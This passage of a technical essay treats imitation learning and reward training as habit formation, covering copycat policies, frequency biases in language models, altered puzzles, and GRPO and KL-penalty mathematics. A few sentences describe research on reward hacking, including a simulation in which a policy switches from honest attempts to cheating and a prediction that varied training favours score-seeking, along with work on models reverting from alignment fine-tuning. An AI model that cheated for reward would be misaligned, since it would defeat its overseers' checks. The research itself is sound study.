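These tendencies can lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator accelerates in 80% of video frames and waits at red lights in the other 20%. A policy that followed the overall frequencies would usually run a red light. A policy that repeated its last action would stay stopped after the light turned green, even though waiting is rarer in its training data. Only the pull towards the most common action is habit in the strict sense, because habit strength is a running average over past training.

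### Policies that copy their last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called the tendency to repeat the last action the copycat problem. If a car waits at a red light for 99 frames and moves off in the hundredth, the rule "do the same as before" predicts every action except the last. Cloned policies can easily learn this rule. Developers usually let a policy see several recent frames, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. But two successive frames also show what the driver has just done, and the policy can copy that.

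Such a policy has low error on both the training data and new recordings, because the new recordings are just as repetitive, so this is not ordinary overfitting. The policy fails when it drives, because the previous action is then its own instead of the expert's. If it has been braking, it keeps braking, whereas the expert in the recordings eventually started moving again.

To measure the problem, Wen and colleagues cloned experts at six simulated movement tasks, then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. Clones that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn less reward, as four of the tasks illustrate.

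| Task | Expert's prediction error divided by clone's | Clone's reward, as a share of expert's | Share after the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 61% | 94% |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 24% | 53% |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 16% | 61% |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 11% | 14% |

Some of the cloned cheetahs never left their resting position. One walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

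The remedy in the last column adds an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns features that make this prediction harder. The adversary also sees the next action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry. In Hopper, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though the error in predicting the expert's next action on new recordings rose about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095.

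A follow-up paper, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), explains when training will favor the copycat. Suppose the driver changes action in 5 of 1,000 frames. A copycat makes 5 errors. A policy that watches the traffic light but misreads 1% of the images makes 10, so the copycat has the lower training loss even though it is useless on the road. If each change of action counts ten times as much, the copycat's loss rises to 50 while the other policy's stays near 10. The researchers find the moments to emphasize by training a network to predict actions from past actions alone and noting where it fails. They call the network's squared error the "action prediction error", but it measures how surprising an action is given the last few actions, whereas the theory of habit compares the action with the long-run average in a situation.

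Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, compared several remedies in a driving simulator. In the 100 hours of training data, the action barely changed in 69% of steps. Their own method trains one part of the network to predict only the change in action, then passes what it learns to a policy that otherwise sees just the current frame. In dense traffic in the training town, this policy completed 52.0 drives on average, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary clone that saw past frames. A policy trained with more emphasis on changes of action completed 41.9. The adversarial method, which had worked with simple inputs, completed only 31.2 with images.

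They also tested directly whether a policy was copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy kept it moving, and replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, so the car seemed to be standing still. The ordinary clone stopped in 41% of cases, although nothing in the scene required it to. Their own policy stopped in 16%.

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes the copycat problem as a significant challenge for imitation learning. One remedy it lists is hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Chuang and colleagues tried a similar method, dropping past frames at random, and the resulting model completed 35.6 drives, hardly more than the ordinary clone.

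A copycat car repeats its last action, which resembles a habit, because its policy has learned to treat that action as a cue. Repeating the action does not strengthen the tendency, since the policy's weights do not change while the car drives. But if the last action counts as part of the situation, "keep braking" is the most common action in that situation and is therefore still a habit. The remedies suggest that the problem is which cues the policy uses, since several make it respond better to the road and none adds a reward to the training signal.

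### Likely sentences and unlikely ones

The effect of training frequencies is easier to see in language models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve.

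One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding means counting back, which is no harder for a strange sentence than for an ordinary one. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by swapping in odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and very unlikely ones by scrambling the word order of those versions. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones.

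GPT-4's mistakes tended to be familiar text. When the last word of the sentence about the bridge was "owl", it wrote "own". With a shift of 10, which is much rarer online, it sometimes produced famous lines instead, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

Accuracy depended on how common the task was, as well as how common the answer was. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which internet text mentions about 150 times less often. With numbers, for which the two orders are about equally common in text, its accuracy was 82% in one direction and 80% in the other, which suggests that the gap for words isn't simply due to sorting backwards being harder.

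These models are now outdated, and reasoning has removed part of the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. On the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letters of words, it was correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Task frequency still mattered when the researchers made the problems harder, for instance by having the model sort words that all began with "i". How likely the answer was mattered even in the original cipher task, where accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

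### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

A model has probably seen the standard answer to a famous puzzle many times in training. If a small edit to the puzzle makes that answer wrong, the most common response is no longer the right one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same color. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

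Every model did worse on the easy, edited puzzles than on the originals. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the edited puzzles, while the older GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, fell from 75% to 20%. On 22 of the 97 edited puzzles, o1 gave a wrong solution that was nearly identical to the original puzzle's. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

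Perhaps the models could not solve the easy problems at all. To check, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with the same logic and a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet. These are some of the scores on those 64 problems:

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited and reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
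| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All the tested models did better when the wording no longer recalled the famous version. The new wording recovered most of the loss for GPT-4o but only a third for o1. Familiar wording was therefore only part of the problem for o1, unless the reworded puzzles still resembled the originals closely enough to prompt the old solutions. o3 gained 5 percentage points, or about three problems, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

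*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Over 30 such pairs, the models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and Claude Opus 4.6 one of the largest.

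The researchers ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results do not show how the models would do with time to reason. These conditions resemble the tight deadlines that bring out habits in people.

The 100 people who took the test showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on real riddles and 80.5% on altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues take this to mean that people reason more flexibly. But they excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining answers came from people who had no practiced answer to suppress. People who knew the riddles by heart might well make the same mistake as the models.

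### A habit or a reasonable prior

Some of these errors may not be habits, because a rational reader who is unsure of the evidence also relies on what is usually true. McCoy and colleagues make this argument with Bayes' rule. If a model decodes letters unreliably, "own" is a better guess than "owl".

One way to state the difference is to compare two possible answers a and b to an input x, and let a number k measure how much the evidence counts:

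$$\log\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} + k\,\log\frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x \mid b)}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the evidence. Bayes' rule sets k at 1. A system that always followed frequency would have k = 0. One partly driven by habit would have a k between 0 and 1, because it would give too little weight to the evidence it had.

Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times as common as "owl" at the end of such a sentence, and that the coded letters favor "owl" by 100,000 to 1. With k = 1, "owl" wins by 100 to 1. With k = 0.5, the letters count for only about 316 to 1, so "own" wins by about 3 to 1. We can't tell from this mistake alone which kind of model made it, because a perfectly rational model would also choose "own" if it read the letters less reliably, so that they favored "owl" by only 316 to 1.

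Several of the findings are ambiguous for this reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This fits both explanations, since more practice should strengthen both a habit and a prior. Reasoning at length often helps, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because a rational model would gain better evidence from it and people can also override a habit when they have time.

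Preferring common answers is not a mistake when there is no evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had encoded them. All shifts were equally likely, yet each model had clear favorites. One version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly favored a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Their statistical model is the equation above with k = 1 and some noise, and the evidence term is zero for these random strings. The same method could estimate k with evidence of known strength, but they leave that for future work.

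The altered riddles rule out k = 0. Changing a few words cut the share of answers that relied on a trick from 83% to 50%, so the models were not reacting only to the look of a riddle.

Tasks where the model clearly has what it needs give better evidence that k is below 1. The reworded puzzles are one example, because they show that a model can often follow logic that it fails to apply to the famous wording. Another is an experiment, cited by McCoy and colleagues, in which models asked to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected the typo. The letters were in the prompt and the instruction was to repeat them, so unreliable decoding is a weak explanation for the error.

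Even these results have a rational explanation if the model is estimating how such a text would normally continue. Suppose there are 10,000 texts about the cowboy, of which 9,990 are meant to be the real riddle and 10 are deliberately altered to say "Monday". If one in a hundred writers copying the real riddle puts "Monday" by mistake, about 100 of the 110 texts that say "Monday" are mistakes, and the answer that follows is probably still the horse. If only one in 10,000 makes that mistake, the literal answer is more likely, by about ten to one. A model could therefore predict internet text correctly and still give the wrong answer to the question it was asked.

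Fascendini and colleagues reply that the label makes no difference, since on either account the model fails to check whether the problem calls for a trick. That is fair if the only question is whether to trust the answer, but the label matters here because the two accounts predict different responses to further evidence. If the model is treating the change as a copying error, a note that the change is deliberate should remove most of the mistakes. If it is following a habit, many should remain despite the note, even when the model can repeat the altered sentence correctly.

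## How reward training changes an imitated policy

Most of the models in the last section had gone through reward fine-tuning and still tended to give the common answer. This is partly because reward training can only score what a model produces, so the frequencies the model learned in pretraining determine which rewards it gets.

### One step of reward training

In a popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers the same prompt several times and a program scores each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training then treats every answer as if a demonstrator had given it, with the advantage as a weight. For a policy that stores one logit per action, each sampled action with score r in a group with average r̄ changes the logits by

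$$z_b \leftarrow z_b + \eta\,(r - \bar r)\,\bigl(A(b) - \pi(b \mid s)\bigr).$$

The last bracket is the action prediction error, as in behavior cloning. An answer that scores above average moves the policy toward that answer, as a demonstration would, and one that scores below average moves it away. If all the answers score the same, whether all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change.

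Suppose a model takes a rare action with probability 0.01, and that this action scores 1 while the usual one scores 0. A group of 8 samples contains the rare action at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every action scores 0, so the policy doesn't change. When the rare action appears once, the average score is 0.125, so the rare action's advantage (its score minus the average) is 0.875 and each of the seven usual actions has an advantage of −0.125. Together the eight updates raise the rare action's logit by 0.875η and lower the usual action's by the same amount. With a learning rate η of 0.2, the rare action's probability rises from 1% to 1.4%.

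If the probability is 0.0001 instead, a successful group still multiplies the odds by about 1.4, but only one group in 1,250 is successful, compared with one in 13 before. Training does not reinforce an action that the model never samples.

A single demonstration would have raised that action's logit by almost η, because cloning makes its largest corrections where the policy was most wrong. In reward training, the average push on a logit is proportional to

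$$\pi(b \mid s)\,\bigl(r(b) - \bar r\bigr),$$

so a rare action gets a weak push however good it is.

### The pull of the reference policy

Developers often add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reward training. With a penalty weight β, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best policy, define

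$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

The objective then equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*. If one output earns reward r and another earns zero, the optimal policy multiplies the old odds of the first against the second by e^(r/β), whatever the old odds were.

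If a policy favors the usual action by 99 to 1 and the rare action has a reward of 1, the factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but only 7.4 at β = 0.5. The table gives the probability of the rare action under the best policy, for this habit and a stronger one.

| Rare action under the reference policy | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | 0.07% |

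At a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the usual action remains more likely even though it earns nothing and the alternative always earns a reward. For the 99:1 habit, the two actions become equally likely when β is about 0.22.

On a log scale, the preference for an action is log π_ref + r/β, the sum of its log-probability under the reference policy and its scaled reward. This resembles Miller and colleagues' weighted sum of habit strength and value, but habit strength keeps changing with the animal's behavior, while the reference policy normally stays fixed.

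### Finding the rare action

Training may not reach the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the 0.01% action 69% of the time, but if the model hardly ever samples that action during training, the action's probability may stay near zero.

To test how much the starting probability matters, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular line from a film. Before this training, they raised the line's probability in some copies by fine-tuning on it and suppressed it in others by running the same loss in reverse. The copies with a raised probability learned quickly, while the suppressed ones never produced the line and learned nothing. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B began at about 3.5% and made no progress for 40 steps before succeeding, while Qwen3-1.7B began at about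 0.5% and failed. Those two models also differ in size and training, so the altered copies are better evidence that the starting probability was responsible.

The limit disappears if failed answers can earn different scores. When Clay and colleagues scored each output by how few edits it needed to match the target, models could learn lines they had initially given almost no probability. Each slightly closer attempt had a positive advantage, and training made the next improvement more likely. Animal trainers avoid the same problem by first rewarding a rat for approaching the lever.

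Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold more precisely in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. In their text game, a key usually opens a chest but jams a fifth of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failure looks the same in both cases. The probability that the lock has changed is therefore 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one move left, switching tools is the better choice once that probability passes 44%.

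The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched tools with exactly these probabilities. The models copied this closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reward training then made the models more decisive in both cases, lowering the first figure to 10% and raising the second to 77%. It did not simply strengthen the familiar action, even though the key had worked in most rewarded games.

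The outcome was different when the researchers made early switching rare in the training games. When the recorded player switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. Training instead cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the policy kept earning rewards with the key and almost never tried the hammer.

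Across 400 runs, the best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, which the researchers could calculate before training. Runs had a 10% chance of learning with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. Larger groups can therefore be worse, because a second winner in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Whether a switch is too rare to learn also depends on the amount of training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch, close to the predicted 15.1.

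In the earlier example, 102,400 attempts make 12,800 groups of 8. An action with probability 0.01 would appear in about 990 of these groups, and one with probability 0.0001 in about 10. If the same threshold applied, the policy would almost certainly learn the first action and probably not the second. The threshold may differ, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half.

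Their results also qualify the claim that reward training cannot reinforce an action the model never samples. The claim is exactly true of a table of separate logits, but a network shares its weights between situations. Most runs learned to switch tools on all nine tested obstacles or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of using that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. The general practice of trying the other tool after a failure had to succeed, but not on that obstacle.

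### Choosing among imitated strategies

If the useful behavior is already common, reward training can do more than increase its frequency. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small language model arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The demonstrations worked either forwards from the starting number or backwards from the result.

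Copies trained on only one method, forward or backward, mastered the problems that suited it but got only 55–65% of the others right. A copy trained on both methods chose between them at random and averaged about 80%. Reward training on longer problems raised its accuracy to at least 95%, because it learned to use each method where it worked best. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, and none of the copies developed a new method.

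The conditions favored selection. When two methods are equally likely, 99% of groups of 8 contain both, so training can nearly always compare them. The researchers used a penalty weight of 0.05, at which a reward of 1 multiplies the odds by about 485 million in the formula above. A penalty that weak would do little to preserve a habit if the model also samples its alternatives. A weaker penalty would not have helped if the missing method was too rare to appear.

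When two actions earn the same reward, training tends to favor the one that starts out more common. The research group Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect. Suppose a model solves a task by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If success by either method scores 1 and failure scores 0, the average score is 0.4, and both methods have an advantage (score minus average) of 0.6. But the model uses A three times as often, so the average push is 0.18 for A and 0.06 for B, and A's lead grows. This resembles Thorndike's law of exercise in that the more frequent response gains more, but the gain still depends on reward and stops once the model no longer fails.

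Training can even favor a lower-reward action for a while if that action starts out more common. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time, while cheating always scores 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to make honest attempts. With more training it switches to cheating, because following the exact gradient in this simple model always leads to the highest reward eventually. The starting policy therefore determines which behavior a short run produces, but its influence fades as training continues.

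An imitated habit does not fade when the alternatives always earn exactly the same reward. A model that gives the right answer out of habit earns the same reward as one that gives it in pursuit of a goal. Geodesic simulated a similar case with two motives that produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. The runs looked identical throughout training, but the motive that was more common at the start came to dominate and determined how the model behaved in new situations. So success under reward training is poor evidence about whether a behavior is habitual or goal-directed.

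### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Reward training can also change features of the output that the score ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for this that biologists know as the Price equation. Let s measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

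$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The first term is positive if the outputs that became more likely also tend to show the trait. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same output, which can happen when researchers measure something inside the network. The second term is zero for a trait visible in the text.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones contain an apology. Apologies then appear in 40% of all answers. If an update makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely, apologies appear in 42%, even though they did not affect the score. If no answer contained an apology, the covariance between apologies and the score would be zero, and the update could not make apologies more common.

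Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt. Only correct answers earned a reward, and the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They measured how much more often the model picked a given wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Their estimates from the equation closely matched the changes in this tendency over 100 updates.

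The equation is true by definition for any update, including one from behavior cloning. The close match mainly shows that its terms can be estimated from a limited number of samples. The equation also requires each output's probability after the update, so it can account for the spread of a trait but cannot predict it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several reward-training pipelines. One of their predictions is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as deliberately seeking a high score.

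*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. If thinking about the score helps in every task, while other skills help only in one, each task strengthens the same tendency. Training on enough different tasks can make up for a low starting probability of thinking about the score, much as successes with different obstacles added up to one habit of switching tools. The result assumes that score-seeking earns more reward on average than the alternatives and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do. If both assumptions hold, reward training could turn an imitator into a model that pursues an outcome, which would not fit the value-free theory of habit.

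### Repetition without reward

If every output receives a score of 1, the advantages are all zero and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged, even if the model repeats its most likely action a thousand times. Under the habit rule, each repetition would have strengthened that action.

The difference comes from subtracting the average score. Without that step, training with a constant score of 1 is behavior cloning on the model's own outputs, and each update makes the sampled output more likely. These changes cancel on average if the model samples from its exact probabilities (see the section on the shared learning rule), but a single model still drifts and can end up always choosing one action by chance.

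In practice the samples often come from a sharper distribution. Developers can lower the sampling temperature below 1, which raises each probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results. A policy that chooses one of two actions 60% of the time will choose it 64% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. Cloning those outputs makes 64% the new probability, and five such rounds raise it to 92% without any reward.

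Training a policy on its own stored outputs pulls it towards what it used to do. Suppose a model now takes an action 80% of the time but took it in only 30% of its stored outputs. Training on those outputs lowers the action's logit by an average of 0.5η per example, where η is the learning rate. The policy then follows a running average of its own past actions, which is how the value-free theory defines habit strength. This is the closest that language-model training comes to an animal forming a habit, because the actions are the learner's own.

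### When the reward disappears or reverses

These rules predict different behavior when the reward changes. Suppose pretraining left the model with a habit of choosing one action over another 99:1, and reward training then made it strongly prefer the rare action. The developers then change the scores and continue training. "Removed" means that both actions score 0, and "reversed" means that the originally habitual action scores 1 and the other scores 0. Only the last learner in the table can find out about the change from its prompt.

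| Learner | Reward removed | Reward reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value-free habit | Keeps the newer action and strengthens it | Keeps it until something else forces a change |
| Cached values | Loses its preference and chooses about equally | Switches back |
| Reward training, no KL penalty | Stays where it is | Switches back, slowly at first |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | Returns to 99:1 for the old habit | Favors the old habit by more than 99:1 |
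| Goals read from the context | Changes when the prompt reveals the new scores | Changes when the prompt reveals the new scores |

All these changes except the last require further training. If the developers stop updating the weights, a model that does not learn from its context will keep behaving as it did.

Without a KL penalty, removing the reward sets every advantage to zero, so a policy trained with GRPO keeps the newer action indefinitely. A value-free habit would produce the same behavior, but the two would respond differently if the other action were later rewarded. Ten thousand unrewarded repetitions should make the habit harder to reverse, while leaving the GRPO policy unchanged.

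If the reward is removed but the KL penalty stays, the objective becomes −β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is highest at the reference policy. At the earlier optimum, the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancelled, so the model now moves back toward the reference policy, at first with a gradient as large as the reward's was. This would look like an old habit returning. Someone who believes that pretraining stores values would predict the same thing, because the penalty is equivalent to a reward of β log π_ref plus an entropy bonus, and log π_ref is the reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers from an imitator. Removing the reward therefore cannot show whether pretraining stores habits or values.

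Replacing the reward with random scores removes it less cleanly. Every action then has the same expected score, so the average update is zero, but individual groups still get unequal scores by chance. Clay and colleagues found that such training can improve performance if the prompts cover a narrow subject in which the model already tends to be right. With broad prompts, it made the models' outputs more random and damaged their abilities. They suggest that common answers benefit because they receive more of the lucky scores. But common answers also receive more of the unlucky ones, so the improvement must come from chance drift or from details that the simple update leaves out.

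Reversal without a penalty is slow at first because the model has almost stopped sampling the old action. For two actions and exact average updates, the time needed to get back to 50:50 is proportional to

$$L + \sinh L,$$

where L is the logarithm of the odds in favor of the newer action. This comes to 54 at 99% and about 5,000 at 99.99%, so training the action from the first level to the second makes it some 90 times slower to reverse. Longer training thus produces more persistence, as in the experiments on habit, though the policy stores no value and repetition alone adds nothing. A learner with cached values shows much less of this, because the stored value of an action that earns 1 never rises above 1.

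A KL penalty limits how far reward training can shift the policy. At β = 0.1, the odds for the newer action level off near 222 to 1, however long training lasts. If the reward is then reversed, reward and penalty both push the policy back towards the old habit, and their combined push is initially twice as strong as either alone. The new optimum favors the old habit by about 2.2 million to 1.

Under these equations, a policy without a KL penalty has no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. Once the probabilities have changed, a table of logits keeps no record of the old ones. A network might keep some record, because its weights also encode what it learned in other situations. If a model trained without a penalty drifts back towards its old habits when the reward is removed, the cause must be those shared weights or some further training signal.

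## What survives further training towards a different goal

The last section left open whether a real network trained without a KL penalty would drift back to its pretrained behavior. If imitation leaves value-free habits, how much of a behavior survives later training should depend on how often the model practiced it, not on whether it once earned a reward. Researchers have mostly tested the effect of practice, by fine-tuning models on more or fewer examples and then training them towards something else.

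### Compression and the pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards the distribution they learned in pretraining, which it calls elasticity. The paper was later published in the 2025 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Their argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives a text the probability p, a program can store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Now suppose that a model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining set and a small fine-tuning set together. It saves the most space by suiting its predictions to the larger set. If a few texts of a third kind then join the pool, the model fits both of the original sets slightly less well. Ji and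 colleagues prove that the change for each set is inversely related to its size, so that, up to a constant factor,

$$|D_1|\,\Delta \mathrm{KL}_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta \mathrm{KL}_2,$$

where |D| is the size of a set and ΔKL is the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and that set. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the fine-tuning set changes about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

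The proof assumes that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. I worry more about the assumption that the model fits all the texts at once, because developers train in stages and a fine-tuning update uses only the current examples.

Suppose a learner sees one action 500 or 50,000 times in the same situation, then sees only the opposite action. The table shows how many opposite examples it takes to bring the first action's probability down to 50%.

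| Earlier examples | Plain average of all examples | Habit rule, α = 0.1 | Cloning with logits, η = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 7 | 16 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 7 | 27 |

Only the plain average gives old examples the lasting weight the theorem assumes. The habit rule favors recent actions, so once a habit is near full strength, more practice does nothing to protect it. In cloning, persistence grows with the logarithm of the amount of practice. A repetition theory can therefore be correct even if a hundred times more data doesn't make a behavior a hundred times more durable.

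Simulations in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) show the same contrast. The learners first learned their behavior from people, then entered an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Networks that trained on just the newest observation went from breaking a rule less than 0.7% of the time to breaking it 99.9% of the time within 500 rounds. A network that kept retraining on its full record broke the rule only 12% of the time after 3,000 rounds, close to the 13% predicted by averaging over that record. The old behavior lasted because the network kept training on the old data, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not keep training on the pretraining text.

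### Positive and negative film reviews

Ji and colleagues looked for elasticity in real models using film reviews from IMDb. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models continued new reviews from their first two to eight tokens, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations.

Models with more training on positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after training on negative reviews. The scores dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep drop as a rebound to the pretrained distribution and the levelling off as resistance to leaving it. They found a similar pattern when the negative reviews came first, and when the second stage used preference training, which makes a chosen response more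 likely relative to a rejected one.

In these results, more practice at writing positive reviews made the positive style less durable, which is hard for a simple repetition account to explain. A single habit strength could not produce this result, because if two strengths go through the same updates, the higher one loses more at each step but never falls below the other. Defenders of the account have to appeal to the far greater amount of practice in pretraining.

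Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of TinyLlama saved after between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Versions with more pretraining lost their positive style faster at first and more slowly later. So did larger models, in a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The pretraining result fits the idea that more pretraining builds a stronger habit to return to. The size result doesn't obviously fit, because being larger doesn't make a model more practiced.

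Even the first result has another explanation. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), models become more sensitive to later changes as they pretrain on more tokens. A more sensitive model would also lose its positive style quickly, even if it had no particular tendency to return to its old behavior.

Training on negative reviews is a poor way to detect a model's pull back toward its original behavior, because the reviews push it in the same direction until it reaches its original score. Later training unrelated to the behavior would be a better test. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless supervised fine-tuning can erase a behavior taught earlier while leaving the model's abilities intact, which looks more like a return to the original behavior than general damage.

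Ji and colleagues also tried to measure resistance directly. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training back towards an earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. With Llama2-7B and general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 from the second checkpoint to the first and 0.202 from the first to the second. But the loss on a set of responses is the entropy of those responses plus the divergence between their distribution and the model's. If the earlier checkpoint wrote more predictable text, the loss would be lower even without resistance.

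### A trace after the behavior has returned

A model can return to its original behavior without returning to its original weights. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether earlier training leaves a trace in such cases. In the film-review experiment, they fine-tuned models on positive reviews for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on negative reviews until the share of positive continuations returned to its original level. They then trained the models on positive reviews again.

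The comparison depends on stopping the second stage when the score matches its original level. Huang and colleagues first tested checkpoints 128 steps apart to find roughly where the score crossed that level, then tested every step in that interval. They accepted a checkpoint only if its score was within half a percentage point of the original, so differences in the third stage could not come from a higher starting score.

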